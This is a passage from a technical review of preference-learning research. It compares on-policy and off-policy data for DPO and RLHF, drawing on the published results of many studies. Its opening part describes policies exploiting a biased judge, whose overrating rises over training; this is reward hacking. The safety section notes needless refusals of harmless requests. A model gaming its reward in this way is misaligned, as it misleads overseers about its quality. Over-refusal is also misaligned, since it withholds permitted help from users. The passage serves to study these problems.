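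Agreement within the ensemble does not guarantee that a label is correct. In a separate check, the oracle agreed with only 76.4% of 6,381 ensemble labels. The policy improved anyway. In a single run that sent only 15% of prompts to the oracle, it reached a similar win rate with 10,400 oracle labels, although the same oracle judged that win rate.

Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share. They use one encoder and learn from the same labels, so all 20 might favour flashy responses, and the method would then never send those responses to the oracle. The oracle in these experiments is itself a reward model rather than a human. It is Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which did slightly worse than guessing on the hard part of RM-Bench.

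Whether AERO saves money depends on what a label costs. Across three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, it used about 110,000 fewer oracle labels than online DPO but 93 more GPU-hours, or about one extra GPU-hour for every 1,200 labels saved. That is an excellent trade if humans provide the labels, but probably a poor one if an 8-billion-parameter reward model does.

### When cheap fresh labels beat expensive old ones

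The coverage bounds suggest a rough test for choosing between trusted labels on old responses and synthetic labels on new ones. With $n$ trusted labels and a coverage coefficient of $C$, the error on the new policy's responses is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$. A very large number of synthetic labels removes the random error but leaves the judge's average bias. With 10,000 trusted labels and $C=100$, the error from the trusted labels is about 0.1 points, so a judge with a bias of 0.05 points is the better source. If the old responses cover the new policy well, with $C=1.1$, that error is about 0.01 points and the trusted labels are better.

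The bias has to be measured on the current policy's responses, because training can increase it. In the example with flashy responses, the judge overrates the starting policy's responses by an average of 0.05 points, which rises to 0.5 after one round of training and 2.2 after two. A judge that passes the test before training can therefore fail it soon after training starts.

Some judges stay accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on problems with known answers that were hidden from the judge. Over all 25,600 responses, the judge had a 95.6% chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not learn to exploit it. This is an easier case than open-ended conversation because the problems were checkable and the run was short.

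For conversation, only trusted labels on new responses can provide a similar check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for responses with unusually high scores but little independent support, and testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it. A small random sample can be enough to expose a large bias. In the example, 100 random pairs from the starting policy would include about three that compare a flashy response with another kind. After the first round, 100 pairs from the updated policy would include about 22, and the judge would be wrong on all of them.

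## Experiments with on-policy and off-policy comparisons

Experiments on preference data rarely change only one variable. A different labeller often judges the fresh responses, and public datasets often contain answers from models stronger than the one being trained. These differences account for much of the disagreement among published results.

### Online feedback against human labels

An early and influential result in favour of fresh responses came from Guo and colleagues in 2024. They trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, in two ways. Offline DPO used existing comparisons with human labels. In online DPO, the model wrote two responses at each step and a much larger model, PaLM 2-L, chose between them. Human raters then compared the results:

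| Task | Preferred online DPO | Tie | Preferred offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (TL;DR) | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

On summarisation, offline DPO improved for about 3,500 steps and then got sharply worse, while online DPO kept improving. Online DPO also produced longer answers, which raters tend to like, but raters scored its answers higher even among those of similar length.

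Online and offline DPO differed in their labels as well as their responses, and the labels greatly affected the results. With PaLM 2-L as the labeller, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of summarisation comparisons judged by Gemini Pro. It won 47% with the mid-sized PaLM 2-S as the labeller and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, which was no larger than the policy. So on this task, fresh responses with weak labels did worse than old responses with human labels. But when Guo and colleagues trained a larger policy, PaLM 2-S, to be helpful, online DPO won 59% of comparisons with offline DPO, even with the smaller PaLM 2-XS as the labeller.

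### How far the best responses are from the starting policy

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, controlled the problem more tightly by making the reward depend only on a response's length. This let them choose whether the best responses were common or rare under the starting policy:

| Test | Best response | Comparisons in the data |
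|---|---|---|
| Mode Length | Average length, which the starting policy often produces | Typical of the starting policy |
| Min Length | As short as possible, which the starting policy rarely produces | Typical of the starting policy |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% of responses cut to much shorter lengths |

Each test fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained a policy against it with PPO. Every update used 64 responses. Some runs generated 64 at a time and others up to 256. With 256, the last of the four updates used responses that were three updates old. Fresher responses sped up learning most in Skew Length, less in Min Length, and made no real difference in Mode Length.

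The Skew Length result is hard to explain by saying that old data simply lack good responses, because these data contained many short ones. All the runs also used a reward model fitted to the same kind of comparisons, with no new labels during training. The runs with fresher samples gained by moving the policy faster towards responses it rarely produced.

Tajwar and colleagues also tested the value of negative examples, which are responses that training makes less likely. They compared DPO, which uses negative examples, with supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, which does not. Without fresh sampling, DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning in Min Length and Skew Length, and about equally well in Mode Length. On-policy DPO, which combines negative examples with fresh responses, did best in both harder tests.

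The pattern held with more realistic preferences. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with a simulated human judge, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model reached higher reward when it trained on responses it had generated more recently. DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning there and on UltraFeedback, where the policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

### Refreshing the responses every few steps

Generating new responses before every update is slow. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* therefore proposes generating new responses while the model trains on earlier ones. How much training on earlier responses hurts performance depends on how quickly they stop resembling the current model's output.

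Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested this with DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the model wrote the responses and received the latest weights every $s$ updates. Training was fully online with $s=1$, while in the offline version the copy never changed, so all the pairs came from the starting model. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored answers to ordinary user requests. The table also includes GRPO. GPT-4o judged the responses for the last two columns, and the first of these columns adjusts for length.

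| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 21.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 38.3% | 38.2% |
| New weights every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| New weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| New weights every 5 updates | – | – | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 60.1% | 50.4% |
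| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

On mathematics, responses up to 100 updates old were as good as new ones. On user requests, a lag of ten updates did not lower the AlpacaEval score. It may have lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points, although the difference was less than two points with an older GPT-4 judge.

Offline DPO achieved 44% to 56% of online DPO's improvement in the first three columns. Its data came from the starting model, so the two methods began with equally good coverage, and a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from that model. This fits the theory of on-policy DPO, in which training also proceeds in batches. However, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the KL reference fixed in some DPO runs and updated it with the generator in others, so the lag may not be the only difference between rows.

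Staleness did more harm in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, where a lag of a few updates slowed PPO. The number of updates is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed, since three large updates can change it more than 100 small ones. DPO also doesn't require its pairs to come from the current policy, whereas PPO discards much of the signal from responses whose probabilities have changed too much.

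### When a model's own responses are the weaker source

The clearest evidence against always using on-policy data comes from Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained five models with two rounds of DPO. In each round, the pairs came either from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models, or from the model being trained. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both kinds of pair, which removes the main confound in the comparison by Guo and colleagues.

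These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. "Existing" means UltraFeedback's responses and "own" means the model's.

| Data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Own | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
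| Existing, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| Own, then existing | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

Llama-3, which had already been through preference training, always learned more from its own responses than from existing ones. The three weakest models always did better with existing responses, though the differences are small for Phi-2 and Pythia. Zephyr, which had only had supervised fine-tuning, did better with existing responses in its first round and much better with its own after that.

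Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits most from diverse pairs. In the later "preference fine-tuning" stage, it benefits most from high-quality pairs.

To separate these properties from on-policy sampling itself, they trained Zephyr on pairs generated by Llama-3. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, but the two responses in each were as similar as those in on-policy pairs. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama-3's responses to UltraFeedback's winning responses 59% of the time, adjusted for length.

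| Source of Zephyr's pairs | Gain in the first round | Gain after a round on existing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 12.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Llama-3 | 5.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | 5.6 points | 12.5 points |

The Llama pairs behaved much like Zephyr's own, so whether the model wrote the responses was not the most important factor in the first round. Sun and colleagues measure "diversity" by how much the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair differ, which is closer to contrast within a pair than to variety across the dataset. Their sampling settings may also have made the two responses in each on-policy pair unusually alike, because the model wrote only two responses per prompt at a fairly low temperature. The best and worst of eight or sixteen samples would differ more.

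### A test for choosing the source

Sun and colleagues also propose a cheap way to tell which stage a model is in:

1. For each prompt, take two responses from the current policy and two from the existing dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the policy's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons.
3. Count the wins over all prompts. If the dataset wins more often, train on the dataset. Otherwise, train on the policy's own responses.

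They used 2,000 prompts and estimate the cost at 3.2% of one pass of DPO training. The derivation starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, which satisfies

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\log\pi_G(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes $\pi_G$ proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$. The aim is to find which source's ranking of responses is closer to that of $\pi_G$. Suppose each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's responses. Then a source's ranking matches the judge's exactly when its own response wins, so agreement can be measured by counting wins.

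Zephyr's responses won 40% of these comparisons before training and 66% after a round on existing data, so the test correctly recommends switching. Llama-3's share was between 62% and 69% throughout, while the shares for Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia stayed below 50%. (The paper prints the formula for the dataset's share, but its scores fit its algorithm only as the policy's share.)

Each of the five models can start a round untrained, after a round on existing data, or after a round on its own responses, which gives 15 starting points. The test picks the better source for 14 of them. The exception is Zephyr after a round on its own responses, where the test picks Zephyr's responses again although existing data give a larger gain. The test also failed badly once when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, which uses a different loss. After Llama-3 had trained on existing data, the test picked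 the model's own responses for the next round, and the model's win rate then fell from 28.9% to 12.7%.

The test measures only which source's answers the judge prefers, so it can't detect the diversity that supposedly matters in the first stage. By this test, Zephyr should have started with Llama's pairs, whose answers GPT-4 Turbo preferred, but those pairs gave less than half the gain of the existing pairs. Still, a developer who is unsure which data to use could run the test in an afternoon, and it would usually identify the right data.

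These results fit coverage theory better than they first appear to. A weak model rarely writes a good response, so its on-policy samples cover good responses poorly, and a dataset from stronger models covers them better. Once training on that dataset has made good responses common, on-policy sampling can refine them.

### Better winners or wider gaps

If existing data help because they contain good responses, the winners should matter more than the losers. Pan and colleagues tested this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has had only supervised fine-tuning. They ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with a large reward model, then varied either the winner or the loser while holding the other fixed. They measured performance by length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

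| Best response as winner, with this loser | Win rate | Worst response as loser, with this winner | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second best | 33.6% | Second worst | 25.8% |
| Middle | 34.2% | Middle | 26.7% |
| Second worst | 34.5% | Second best | 30.9% |
| Worst | 36.5% | Best | 36.5% |

Better winners added 10.7 points, while worse losers added 2.9. Better winners also widen the gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were identical, while better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar in size.

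They then replaced some of the losers with the model's own responses. With strong winners, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, the best result in the study, although the score on TruthfulQA fell by about two points. With weak winners, the win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Using 20% instead of 10% made no further difference.

Replacing all the losers changes what DPO does. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, each DPO step is proportional to

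$$\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l),$$

with a weight that is close to one half when $\beta$ is small. If the losers come from the current policy, the second term averages to zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0.$$

Only the winners' term remains, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, along with a smaller correction that acts as a weak KL penalty. DPO with fixed winners and on-policy losers scored 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning on the same winners. On-policy losers therefore don't give the full benefit of on-policy training, which also finds and reinforces the policy's own best responses.

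### Learning from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can become much better than the winners in its data, contrary to what Pan and colleagues suggest. Geng's team started from the same Tülu model and used about 271,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took one response from a small Qwen 2.5 model and one from an even smaller model, and always counted the larger model's response as the winner, without anyone judging the two.

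| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average score of the model that wrote the winners | Tülu's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | Several much stronger models | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 data include responses from 70-billion-parameter models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Pairs of responses from two small models worked just as well. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses helped only when those responses came from a model stronger than Tülu.

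A formula that Pan and colleagues derive explains how this can happen. If winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and losers independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Only the ratio of the two sources matters, so neither has to be good. In this example with $\beta=1$, the reference policy writes good responses more often than either source does:

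| Response | Reference policy | Source of winners | Source of losers | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.06 |

Good responses are rare in both sources but five times as common among the winners as among the losers, so DPO makes them much more likely. If the losers came from the reference policy instead, DPO would exactly reproduce the distribution of the winners, and the probability of a good response would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. Geng and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training it on the reverse preference lowered the score to 63.2.

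They also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier, in which each model is a direction in feature space and its accuracy depends on the cosine between that direction and the true one. Let the cosines be $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the model that supplies winners and $\alpha_r$ for the one that supplies losers. The useful signal is

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2).$$

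A student that is right 70% of the time (cosine 0.6) can learn from two teachers that are right 60% and 56% of the time (cosines 0.3 and 0.2). The proof requires the teachers' signal to exceed the harm from errors that the teachers and student share. Shared errors are close to zero when the directions are drawn at random in many dimensions. Language models probably share more errors because they train on similar text, so the theorem is better evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

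This work weakens the claim that off-policy data cover too little. The Qwen responses came from other models and were no better than Tülu's own, but Tülu could learn from how they differed from each other and move further in the same direction. In theory, this is possible when responses share features.

Preference training can also push a model far beyond the examples it was trained on. Geng and colleagues took a Llama model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. It then wrote 81 on average, turning nearly every word into a heading. The comparisons didn't show how many headings would be too many. More worryingly, training Tülu on answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with answers from the 32- or 14-billion version made it worse than before training. The probabilities of both the preferred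 and the rejected answers fell, so DPO may have been suppressing answers better than Tülu's own.

The two studies of Tülu disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that better winners stopped helping once they reached the level of the model being trained, and that wider gaps stopped helping beyond about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. But they averaged results over 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning and coding. Pan and colleagues found the largest effects on AlpacaEval, where going from the second-worst winners to the best added 10.7 points, compared with 1.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K. The quality of the winners may matter most for the style and helpfulness that a language-model judge rewards.

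### Training models to refuse harmful requests

In safety training, responses from the model being trained can make better preference data than responses from several strong models. *More is Less* (2025) compares ways of building DPO pairs and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer out of the model. For every model family, the rate was lowest when the model being trained wrote both responses and a reward model chose the safer one. The rate was higher when the preferred response came from GPT-4o or another stronger model and the rejected one came from the model being trained. Choosing both responses from a pool written by several models gave a rate between these two.

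A plausible reason is that a winner from GPT-4o differs from the model's own answer in many ways besides safety, such as vocabulary, formatting and length. DPO can then separate winners from losers by which model wrote them. When both answers come from one model, these differences mostly disappear, and safety accounts for more of the remaining difference.

Training on pairs of a model's own answers can still make it less safe. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, such pairs made Llama-3 refuse less often. Most of them compared one refusal with another, whereas the two answers in a pair need to differ in safety and in little else.

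A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a developer also needs to measure refusals of harmless requests. In the human ratings that Guo and colleagues collected for harmlessness, online DPO had an average quality score of 4.41 out of 5 and offline DPO had 3.57, but a single score doesn't separate harmful answers from needless refusals.

### Conditions under which each source won

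No policy of published size in these studies had more than 8 billion parameters, and language models or reward models produced many of the scores. With those limits, the results sort by condition as follows:

| Condition | Better source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model already writes better answers than the dataset | Its own responses | Llama-3 reached 44.5% after two rounds, against 27.8% with existing data (Sun and colleagues) |
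| The model writes worse answers than the dataset | Existing responses | Zephyr reached 20.8% in its first round, against 13.7% with its own (Sun and colleagues) |
| A weaker model has become competitive by training on existing data | Its own responses | Zephyr then reached 33.3%, against 23.8% with more existing data (Sun and colleagues) |
| The best responses are rare under the starting policy | Fresh responses | Min Length and Skew Length (Tajwar and colleagues) |
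| The best responses are already common | Little difference | Mode Length (Tajwar and colleagues) |
| The labeller of fresh summaries is much larger than the policy | Fresh responses | 82% of comparisons with offline DPO (Guo and colleagues) |
| The labeller of fresh summaries is no larger than the policy | Existing responses with human labels | Online DPO won only 36% (Guo and colleagues) |
| Generating responses at every step is too slow | Responses from 10 to 100 updates ago | About equal to online DPO on mathematics (Lanchantin and colleagues) |
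| Strong winners are already available | Existing pairs, with about 10% on-policy losers | 39.4%, against 34.5% without them (Pan and colleagues) |
| No stronger model or judge is available | Pairs from two weaker models of different quality | 63.4, against 63.0 with data from strong models (Geng and colleagues) |
| The aim is to resist harmful requests | The model's own responses, ranked for safety | Lowest attack success rate in every model family (*More is Less*) |

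## Whether coverage explains the advantage of on-policy data

On-policy training often beats training on fixed comparisons, but this doesn't prove that better coverage is the reason. Online runs also present their data in a different order and usually use a separate reward model. If coverage were the whole explanation, an offline learner would do as well as an online one once its data covered the same responses.

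### Five explanations put to the test

Tang and colleagues tested this prediction and four rival ones on public comparison data for summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They relabelled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and treated its preferences as the ground truth. The offline policy trained directly on those labels. The online policy generated its own responses, and a smaller preference model fitted to the same labels chose the better one in each pair. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

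At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally had a higher win rate than the offline policy, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. If anything, the comparison favoured the offline learner, because Tang and colleagues tried several settings for it and only one for the online learner.

To test whether coverage explains the advantage, researchers trained an offline policy on every labelled pair from the online run, in random order. This policy did little better than one trained on the original data, except on general chat, where it came close to the online result. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Heavier shuffling made the results worse, but light shuffling did not.

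**Quality.** The final online policy generated both responses in every pair, and the true judge labelled the pairs. The offline policy trained on these pairs was only slightly better than the starting model.

When used as judges, offline policies picked the winner in 60% to 70% of the original pairs. Online policies did so in less than 50%, although they wrote better responses. Among offline runs, this accuracy had little relation to win rate.

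With the loss function changed to plain supervised training on the winner of each pair, online training still did better on most datasets. But training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as the online run.

As policy size increased to 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online and offline training shrank slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data shrank much more on two of the three datasets tested.

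### What the shuffling test rules out

The coverage bounds describe the policy that best fits the data, and the best fit doesn't depend on the order of the examples. The shuffled data should also cover the final online policy fairly well. If that policy hardly changed during the last tenth of its run, no response would be more than about 10 times as likely under it as in the shuffled data. The failure with shuffled data therefore suggests a problem with how training searches for a good policy, not with what an ideal learner could learn from the data.

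The results for the loss function and model size fit this reading. Shuffled data worked well with a simpler loss, and better with larger models. So Tang and colleagues have good evidence that coverage alone doesn't explain the gap for small models trained with IPO, but weaker evidence about large models.

Their test of quality is weaker evidence against the coverage account than it appears. Both responses in each pair came from a policy far from the starting model, so no label marked the starting model's ordinary responses as worse. Offline training went better when the starting model had written at least one of the two responses. The data may need to cover the responses the policy gives at the start of training as well as those it should learn to give.

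Later work supports some of these findings and limits others. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that slightly old responses do little harm. But Pan and colleagues obtained large gains from better winning responses, and Geng and colleagues trained a model successfully on pairs from two other models. High-quality responses can therefore help offline training, and responses don't always need to be close to the starting model.

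### Extra solutions on unseen responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, attribute the gap to the number of policies that minimise the DPO loss. They prove that any policy obtained by fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained this way.

Their example closely resembles the three-response counterexample of Song and colleagues, in which the reference policy never generates the third response. Here the data contain a single comparison, with the first response preferred to the second. Any policy that never generates the second response minimises the DPO loss, even one that generates the third 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't reach that policy.

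Like the earlier counterexample, this one depends on an exact zero. If the reference probability were one in a billion instead of zero, with $\beta=0.1$, a reward model could lead PPO to the same bad policy by scoring the third response about 2.2 points above the first, and no label would contradict that score. With unrestricted rewards and no zero probabilities, the two methods have the same solutions, so the outcome in practice depends on which solution training finds.

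In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, the reward model also overrated unseen responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23.

Their language-model experiments only partly support the coverage account. They began with a Llama-2-7B model that had never been trained on the responses in their safety dataset. DPO made 55.4% of its answers safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, but the answers remained much less helpful than PPO's.

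On programming problems, iterative DPO failed to improve a model even with fresh responses and nearly perfect labels. Test cases decided which programs were correct. Given five attempts at each introductory problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% before either method was applied, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. This doesn't show that DPO is unsuitable for such tasks. The data were not fully on-policy, because Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the winner when the model found none. PPO also scored only 18.0% before they improved its settings. In later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO did as well as GRPO on mathematics.

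### Why there might be no gap at all

Swamy and colleagues approach the question from the other side in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They first prove that online and offline training should give the same result under four conditions:

1. The reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions. (A policy expresses a reward through the log-probabilities it gives to responses.)
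2. Both methods fit the same comparisons by maximum likelihood.
3. Every optimisation finds an exact solution.
4. If there is a reference policy, the policy class contains the best-fitting solutions.

Under the first two conditions, both methods find the same best-fitting rewards. Reinforcement learning then turns each reward into its optimal policy, which DPO would have found directly. Sampling adds no information about human preferences beyond what the offline learner already has.

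The theorem holds however poor the coverage is. But when coverage is poor, many policies can fit the data equally well, and the theorem guarantees only that both methods choose from the same set. Song and colleagues can prove a separation despite the theorem because they limit the size of the reward model's scores but not of DPO's implicit rewards.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the conditions on what the models can express, while keeping unlimited data and exact optimisation. If only the policy class is too limited, RLHF is at least as good as DPO and sometimes better, and online DPO can't always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO is at least as good as RLHF. If both are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, but online DPO can beat both. Since the data are unlimited, a shortage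 of comparisons can't cause any of these differences.

### Judging as an easier task than writing

In practice a gap appears even when the two models are almost the same network. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR summarisation with the DPO loss throughout. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the original comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The policy generated them all in one batch before training. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. In the last column, the comparisons came from the fine-tuned model itself, with labels from GPT-4o:

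| Training | 1.4B, human comparisons | 2.8B, human comparisons | 1.4B, own comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% | 58.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% | 65.2% |

Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to judging being simpler to learn than writing. It's easier to check a completed sudoku than to know which number to write first. To choose its next token well, a policy must in effect know the value of every way the response could continue:

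$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y\,\text{beginning with}\,(s,a)} e^{r(y)},$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token. Even if $r$ is a simple rule, this sum may be very complicated.

The explanation also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. The reward model then finds a simple rule that fits the labels, and reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO has to search among all policies using the same amount of data.

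Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model trained to find sparse solutions can reduce it to about $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, the second figure is about 109 times smaller, ignoring constants.

Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that judging summaries is simple. When reward models chose the best of several summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, one with 1.4 billion parameters chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion.

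They then tried to make judging a summary no easier than writing one. In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need almost no planning. Online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another experiment, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human summary the model can't see. Judging a summary by ROUGE-L requires knowing roughly what the hidden summary says, and anyone who knew that could write it. Online DPO scored 0.352 and offline DPO 0.354.

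### Judging without being able to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. They agree that DPO's implicit reward is often less accurate than a separate reward model. But they prove that the implicit reward can learn to rank responses correctly without the policy becoming much more likely to generate correct ones. It can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct responses rises by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, a model that solves a problem once in a trillion attempts could learn to rank every correct response above every incorrect one while still solving the problem only about once in 45 million attempts.

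They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After training, a one-billion-parameter policy could not write a single correct route, even though its implicit reward identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for a separate reward model.

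Razin and colleagues instead blame the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation, which is similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of the response's specific tokens, so raising it for one response may lower it for a paraphrase. In a simple test, they trained both kinds of reward model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

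Results on ordinary preference data were less extreme. With six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separate reward models usually did better on paraphrased or translated responses, but implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. On the *RMGAP* (2026) benchmark, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4%, while four separate reward models of similar size averaged 62% to 70%. The DPO model and the reward models had different training data, so this comparison is only weak support.

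The theorem shows that a policy can judge well without writing well. This doesn't entirely refute Swamy and colleagues, whose claim is about how much data training needs to find a good solution. But the Hamiltonian experiment is hard to reconcile with a general rule that policies learn to judge less efficiently whenever writing is hard.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The last column of the table holds coverage fixed, because the offline comparisons came from the same model that began the online run. Online DPO from that model had an advantage of only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 when the offline data were human comparisons of summaries from many sources. The coverage account predicts this smaller advantage. If online DPO did better simply because a reward model learns more from the same labels, it should have kept more of its advantage. The labeller also changed from humans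 to GPT-4o, which complicates the comparison because GPT-4o judged the results too. Generating new summaries from the DPO-trained model then brought the win rate to 65.2%. One would expect this if the old data no longer covered that model well, but the model also received an extra round of training.

Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data are a problem for both accounts. The data had the same coverage as an online run, and a separate preference model labeled them, so an offline learner could also benefit from that model's simpler rule. The offline learner still did worse than the online one in most cases.

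**A reward as complex as the policy.** The experiment with two-word summaries doesn't distinguish between the accounts, because shorter responses are also easier to cover. If every token is 10% more likely under the new policy, a 53-token summary is 156 times as likely, but a five-token one is only 1.6 times as likely. The ROUGE-L experiment is more informative. The offline comparisons again came from the fine-tuned model, but new responses from the DPO-trained model gave no improvement. If coverage alone explained the advantage of on-policy data, they should have given some. However, the reward model may have been unable to predict the hidden summaries, in which case it would have labelled the new responses too poorly for them to help much.

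Tang and colleagues gave the offline learner labels from the true judge, while the online learner had only a smaller model's imitation of them. The online learner still won, so better labels did not make up for the offline learner's older responses. But more fresh responses don't always help much. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, the win rate of their smaller model rose only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

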